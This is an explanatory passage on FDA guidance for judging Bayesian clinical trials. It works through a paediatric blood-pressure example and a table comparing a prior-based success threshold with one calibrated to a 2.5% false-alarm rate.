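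The FDA describes three ways to decide whether a trial has succeeded. The company can set the required posterior probability so that the false-alarm rate stays at 2.5%. It can interpret the posterior probability directly, if the prior accurately summarises what people knew beforehand. Or it can weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

The first method can cancel the effect of the prior. Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure drug in children, and the trial's estimate will have a standard error of 2 mmHg. The drug works in adults, so the company, after allowing for differences between adults and children, adopts a bell-curve prior centred on a benefit of 3 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 2. This gives a 93% probability of some benefit before the trial. If success means a posterior probability above 97.5%, an estimate of 2.5 mmHg is enough.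 But a useless drug would produce an estimate at least that high in 10% of trials. To reduce this to 2.5%, the company would have to require a posterior probability of 99.3%, and therefore an estimate of 3.9 mmHg, the same as an ordinary significance test would require without a prior.

When the company and the FDA agree not to fix the false-alarm rate, the FDA suggests other checks. One is the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, argues that this figure is more relevant than the false-alarm rate. Harrell advises the FDA on biostatistics. The FDA also recommends simulating trials in which the true effects follow a different prior from the company's. The table does this for both rules, with a sceptic who centres the same bell curve on zero:

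| | Rule that uses the prior (at least 2.5 mmHg) | Rule with a 2.5% false-alarm rate (at least 3.9 mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive conclusion if the drug has no effect | 10% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a positive conclusion if the company's prior is right | 56% | 37% |
| Positive conclusions that are wrong if the company's prior is right | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Positive conclusions that are wrong if the sceptic's prior is right | 9% | 4% |

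If the company is right, using the prior makes the trial much more likely to succeed and adds very few mistakes. If the sceptic is right, about one positive conclusion in eleven is wrong. The company and the FDA can argue before the trial about which prior fits the evidence from adults. An unexplained threshold of 2.5 mmHg would give the same error rates but leave them no stated assumption to examine.
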